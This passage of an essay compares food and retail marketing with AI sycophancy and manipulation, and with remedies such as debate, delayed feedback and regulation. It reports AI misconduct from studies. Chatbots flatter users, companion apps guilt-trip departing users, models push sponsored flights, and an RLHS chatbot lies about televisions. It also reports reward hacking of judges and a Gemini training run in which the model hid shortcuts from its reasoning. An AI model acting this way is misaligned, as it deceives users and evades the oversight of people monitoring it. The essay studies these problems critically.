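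OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

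As with the cheese puffs, the company kept the version people came back for, and nobody seems to have wanted a flattering model. Food and scarcity cues suggest that the harm should show up late, but users complained within hours. They may have noticed because HH's flattery was so blatant, or because people could compare its answers online. OpenAI restored a milder version, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it too had been sycophantic. That version stayed the default until August.

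Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT's flattery caused, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. But they do show that quick complaints about one version aren't evidence that the milder version before it was safe.

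OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try early versions. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. It validated users less, and a team of psychiatrists found it better at recognizing mental health problems.

However, OpenAI kept part of the old measure. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less weight on time spent and clicks than on whether people have done what they came to do, but says the company also watches how often they return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". HH had done well by that measure. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and shared a goal of 5% more daily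 users by the end of the year.

People return to things that flatter them as well as things that are useful. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, but it does make frequent return a poor sign of benefit. Some users were certainly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests, partly over its successor's colder personality. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. They may have been hooked on flattery, or they may have liked a warmer companion and known what they were losing.

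What a model learns from users also depends on which action the company counts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, then testing three versions on at least a million real user prompts each. Stronger training earned more of these reactions, but the most strongly trained version began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often leave a heart when they say thanks and goodbye. If the company had counted minutes instead, the chatbot would have learned to prolong conversations.

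### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn more when people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of them respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people sorted 200 replies from each app. These are the shares that used guilt, fear of missing out or some other emotional pressure:

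| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly assigned reply, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how inclined they would be to stop using such an app.

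| Companion's reply | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| It exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

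The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" is large mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. The extra time was less than a minute and a half.

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute conversation, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The promise worked just as well after five minutes. In Hall's first feeding trial, people similarly ate more without liking the food more. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the companion's feelings.

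The promise of one more thing is the closest match to "2 left", because both suggest the user will miss something by leaving now. It kept people longest and didn't significantly raise their inclination to quit. A company that tested all five tactics and dropped any that annoyed customers would therefore keep this one and probably drop guilt and physical restraint.

The study doesn't show that any company selected its replies this way. Companions may produce clingy replies because the fiction and online chat they were trained on are full of clingy lovers. The experiments also involved a single conversation with paid strangers, so they can't show what months of such farewells do to someone attached to a companion. And in three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, though the share rose above half in some of the longest.

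### Sponsored recommendations

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI (2026) says that the ads don't influence the model's answers. Early evidence from Search Engine Land fits this claim, as it reports that only 3.63% of advertisers also appeared in answers. Keeping ads out of answers removes the most direct temptation to favor advertisers, but a company that sells ads still earns more when people use its product more.

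Two experiments from April 2026 tested what happens without that separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested to 23 models that they favour certain airlines, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poorer (49%).

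Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested real choices by having 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book from a catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them, 26.8% did, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. Adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning lowered it only to 55.5%, and that drop could also be chance. Without the labels, fewer than one person in four noticed any bias.

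It is harder to say whether this hurt anyone than when a traveller pays twice as much for a flight. Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Since Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, they were probably as good as the others, and a reader steered from one decent novel to another loses little. But most people in every group took the dollar, so they can't have valued any of the books much. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books they had promoted.

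In both experiments, researchers instructed already trained models to favour sponsors but didn't train them on the resulting sales. The models Wu and colleagues tested differed widely in how readily they put the sponsor first, and training on commissions would reward the answers that put the sponsor first most persuasively.

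## What keeps approval tied to benefit?

Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price of the alternative, and travellers keep booking it. The company could change the judge by warning travellers about the sponsorship. It could change the signal by training the model on what travellers thought once they had seen the cheaper fare, or limit the search by training it less hard on bookings. A government could restrict the options by forbidding sponsored recommendations. Most of these remedies have been tried on food or in shops as well as on language models.

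### Warning labels

Since 2016, Chile has required black octagonal labels on packaged food that is high in sugar, saturated fat, sodium or calories. *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2021) found that households bought 3.5% fewer calories and 10.2% less sugar in the law's first phase than earlier trends predicted. Chile restricted advertising to children and sales in schools at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the labels. Some manufacturers also got rid of labels by changing their recipes.

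Legislators have proposed warnings for chatbots too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some people saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger banner added that this harms relationships and well-being, and a weaker one mentioned only that the chatbot was AI.

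The weak banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Their belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09, which could be chance, and their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

The contrast in the title is sharper than the one in the data. A fall of 0.09 isn't very different from one of 0.11. The true effect on people's sense of being right could also be as large as 0.2, above the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. But even 0.2 would probably undo only a small part of flattery's effect. With the banners, people also still felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be how the flattery works.

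The banner stayed on the screen whatever the chatbot wrote, so it gave the developer no reason to change the model. A label that appeared only on models that failed a sycophancy test would be closer to Chile's octagon, and it might do more good by pushing developers to change their models than by warning users.

### Help for raters

A shopper is more likely to learn each product's flaws from two rival salesmen than from one. *Debate* applies this idea to AI. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one.

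Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Questioning a single adviser resembles ordinary preference training, in which raters hear only from the model they are rating.

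With two statements to choose from, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, and with groups of that size, the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise they report, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is not statistically significant.

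Earlier results on helping raters are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested other kinds of help and found that none beat letting people question a model freely. Written criticisms can help people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invent flaws, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which every method failed more often as the system under review grew stronger, so help may work least well on the strongest systems, where raters need it most.

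AI judges benefited from debate less consistently than people did. In one of the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debates to train models. One model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, the first replies, and an AI judge rules. Carro and colleagues describe such work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) compared with ordinary training on an AI's judgments. They also cite an experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker judge improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

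### Changing the eater

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, changes the eater rather than the food by imitating a gut hormone that helps people feel full. In a 2017 trial by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 adults with obesity took the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for 12 weeks. When they could eat freely for a day, they ate about 24% fewer calories on the drug. They also had fewer cravings and less of a preference for fatty, energy-dense food, so the drug seems to change what people choose as well as how much they eat. The drug's maker paid for the trial, but later studies have also found large cuts in intake.

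Use of the drug is also evidence about welfare. Someone who pays for an injection to want less food is like the party guest who hoped the host would take the chips away. It is hard to argue that this person's earlier eating simply showed what was good for them.

But semaglutide doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of which foods are nourishing, and a person who eats a quarter less of a poor diet also gets fewer vitamins. In a follow-up of another trial, people regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping the drug. Food companies have also begun adapting. In 2024 Nestlé announced a line of small, high-protein frozen meals for people taking these drugs, which may be what they need. But companies could use the same recipe search to find snacks that still appeal to people with little appetite.

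A developer can choose different raters or combine their judgments. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted votes from panels of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

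### Waiting for the consequences

A shop can change the signal it uses, without changing its customers, by subtracting returns from sales. This is practical because about 30% of products bought online are returned, according to NYU Stern. In the Asian field experiment, subtracting returns was enough to remove the advantage of pressure messages over helpful ones. The measure still misses customers who regret a purchase but keep it.

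*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a similar delay into training. A chatbot advised simulated customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see the specifications. Each customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it was 0.8 for a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800.

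When the researchers trained a small model on ratings given at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot described two televisions as 8K when none of the three on offer was. The researchers then changed only the timing of the ratings, so that customers rated the chat after learning how their purchase turned out. Satisfaction and benefit then rose together, and the chatbot told customers that it had no 8K television to sell. In a separate study with real people, the model trained on these later ratings also left them better off and more satisfied.

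This is the clearest demonstration that approval can diverge from benefit when raters don't know the consequences, and that telling them the consequences can realign the two. But another language model played the customers during training, and whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to look up, whereas no simulator can predict how a marriage will go.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes do little harm because the simulator has no access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't use it to influence those outcomes. Even without that influence, training can favor responses that benefit from the errors. If the simulator always overrated one brand, a chatbot that happened to recommend that brand would receive a higher reward, and training would make the recommendation more common.

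For personal advice, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, which users could freely choose or leave. They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest is just busy. "Probably" may be a fair answer each time, but after some weeks it has kept the person from facing the obvious, which ratings of single answers would not show.

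They suggest several signals that differ in cost. Developers could score each answer for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as comforting people without endorsing everything they say. They could also train a model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. The most expensive method is to ask people weeks later and prefer the conversations that left them with less regret. The cheaper signals are proxies, so a wide search could find answers that only look like good coaching.

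Anderson and colleagues make the mode optional to avoid paternalism, and users could overrule its advice. That answers much of the objection, but people who enjoy flattery may be the last to turn it off. Similarly, in the grocery delivery programme in Chicago and Los Angeles, customers who had swapped items at the door were less likely than others to rule out future swaps. Nobody has yet built and tested the mode.

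### Giving other people a veto

A flattering answer to someone's question about a quarrel can harm the other person involved, who doesn't get to rate the answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to stand in for that person during training.

The model reads about a conflict, names three people besides the user who have a stake in it, and writes ten varied answers. A frozen copy of the model classifies each answer as endorsing the user's action or pushing back, then predicts whether each of the four people would accept that verdict. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes. For example, a busy researcher who asks whether to have AI write his conference reviews may accept the answer that he should put himself first, but the people who submitted the papers would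 veto it.

When users said they meant to do something harmful, the share of clear verdicts that endorsed them fell from 34.4% to 3.4%, averaged over four small models. On posts from the Reddit forum where the top reply had blamed the poster, the rate at which a model sided with the poster fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. But a model that the researchers trained to stay neutral more often accepted users' framing of harmful behaviour. It told a man who had cheated on his girlfriend, "Your feelings are valid".

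However, on the Reddit posts, the trained model also blamed more people whom the top reply had cleared. The veto itself may cause this, since a controlling husband would surely veto advice to leave him. Some of the trained models also answered as if they were the injured party, describing their own hurt feelings, until the researchers added another round of training. An AI judge scored all the results against crowd verdicts, so it remains unknown whether users or their friends ended up better off.

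### Searching less

Stopping early sacrifices little. The tasters' score for the green tea cookie fell by less than a point when the sweetener was well short of its best level. Similarly, in the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N for language models, going half the distance from the original model to the peak brings three-quarters of the peak gain. If the peak came at 100 answers, choosing from five or six would be enough to get three-quarters of the gain.

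A divergence budget limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, but if raters have blind spots, the developer needs a measure of benefit other than their approval to set the budget well. More comparisons allow further optimization, with sharply diminishing returns, but they don't correct the raters' own errors.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective limit, which blocks the search in one direction and leaves it free in the others. When a user holds a false belief, training subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses it. The smallest penalty that stops endorsements from becoming more common than they were before training is

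penalty = (1/strength) × log(*E*/*C*)

where *E* is the average of e^(strength × reward) over the starting model's endorsements, and *C* is the same average over its corrections. If *E* is smaller than *C*, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all ways of preventing the increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training least, as measured by KL divergence.

In the earlier example, every correction scores 1 point, nine in ten endorsements score 0, and the tenth, the charming one, scores 3. Training at strength 0.5 requires no penalty on endorsements. The required penalty is 0.07 points at strength 1 and 0.86 at strength 2. Training at strength 2 would raise the share of endorsements from 30% to 71% without the penalty, which keeps the share at 30%.

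But the penalty is the same for every endorsement of a false belief, so it doesn't stop training from favouring the charming ones. After training at strength 2, the model would endorse false beliefs exactly as often as before, but the share of those endorsements that are charming would rise from 10% to 98%.

The proof also assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, that every answer either endorses the belief or doesn't, and that the developer knows during training which beliefs are false and which answers agree with them. Shapira and colleagues admit that identifying agreement is hard, because an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. They haven't trained a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

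### Taxing and forbidding options

Since April 2018, Britain has taxed soft drinks at 18 pence a litre if they contain at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence from 8 grams. The government announced the levy two years ahead, and companies used the time to change their recipes. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) found that the share of drinks above the lower threshold fell from about half in 2015 to 15% in early 2019. Pell, Mytton and colleagues (2021) found that a year after the tax began, households were buying about as much soft drink as earlier trends predicted, but with about 10% less sugar in it.

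The government also asked companies to cut the sugar in foods such as biscuits and cereals by 20%, without a tax, but by 2020 they had cut it by 3.5%. Geoffrey Bible said about Lunchables that a company would lose customers to its rivals if it were the only one to cut sugar. The difference in results fits his point, because a tax applies to the rivals too.

Governments have been slower to act on false scarcity, though a 2005 European directive already forbids traders to state falsely that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing that directive with a regulation that keeps its list of forbidden practices and adds new ones. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the additions would include false claims that a product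 is almost sold out.

The bigger change would be in enforcement. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, whereas a directive works through 27 sets of national laws. With a regulation and a companion measure, the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

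Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has let Britain enforce its ban on false time limits more strongly, because the competition authority can now fine companies up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. That November, the authority began investigating the furniture seller Wayfair, partly over whether its timed sales ended when they were supposed to. The United States relies on a general ban on deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces case by case. Its staff named false timers and false low-stock messages as examples in a 2022 report.

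An authority can ask for warehouse records, which a shopper can't, so it could use these laws against false stock messages that outsiders find hard to check. The laws don't apply to true messages, yet the flash-sale retailer's returns rose even though its stock counts were accurate. A shop could also make "2 left" true by putting out only two pairs at a time.

The European proposal might also cover some chatbots. It would forbid traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a companion app that tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye seems a plausible example. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, list AI agents among the parts of the proposal that still need closer study.

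### When the remedy becomes the target

In 2018 the maker of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut the drink's sugar from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per 100 millilitres, just under the threshold for the tax. Many other drinks ended up in the same narrow range. The government has since announced that it will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in 2028.

The companies were responding to the tax, but they still removed more than half the sugar, which was much of what the government wanted. A badly chosen threshold would do less. If a government taxed hyperpalatable food as Fazzino and colleagues define it, the maker of the cheese puff could escape the tax by cutting its sodium from 0.9% to 0.29%. The puff would be less salty, but it would still have 560 calories per 100 grams and disappear just as fast.

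Google had a worse result with a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have overestimated the improvement and been less likely to catch the remaining shortcuts.

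The sugar tax worked better because the easiest way to avoid it was to use less sugar. A model can most easily avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by writing less about the shortcut, even while still taking it. If a penalty on agreement detects only plain endorsements, a model can increase its reward either by correcting the user or by implying agreement without stating it.

Better design can help. South Africa taxes each gram of sugar above 4 grams per 100 millilitres, so a company saves money with every gram it removes down to that level and has no reason to stop at a higher threshold. Google's policy is not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and it cites the accidental run as an example of why. The same caution applies to the follow-up surveys that Anderson and colleagues want to use first for evaluation and then for training, because a developer that trains on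 the regret people report a month later needs another way to find out whether those people are better off.

Regulators can also change the rules as companies adapt. The European proposal would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its new digital rules, and it would let the Commission add manipulative designs to the forbidden list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list, since shops can also mislead people offline. Even then, the Commission would need months to add a design to the list, while a shop can test a new message in two weeks.
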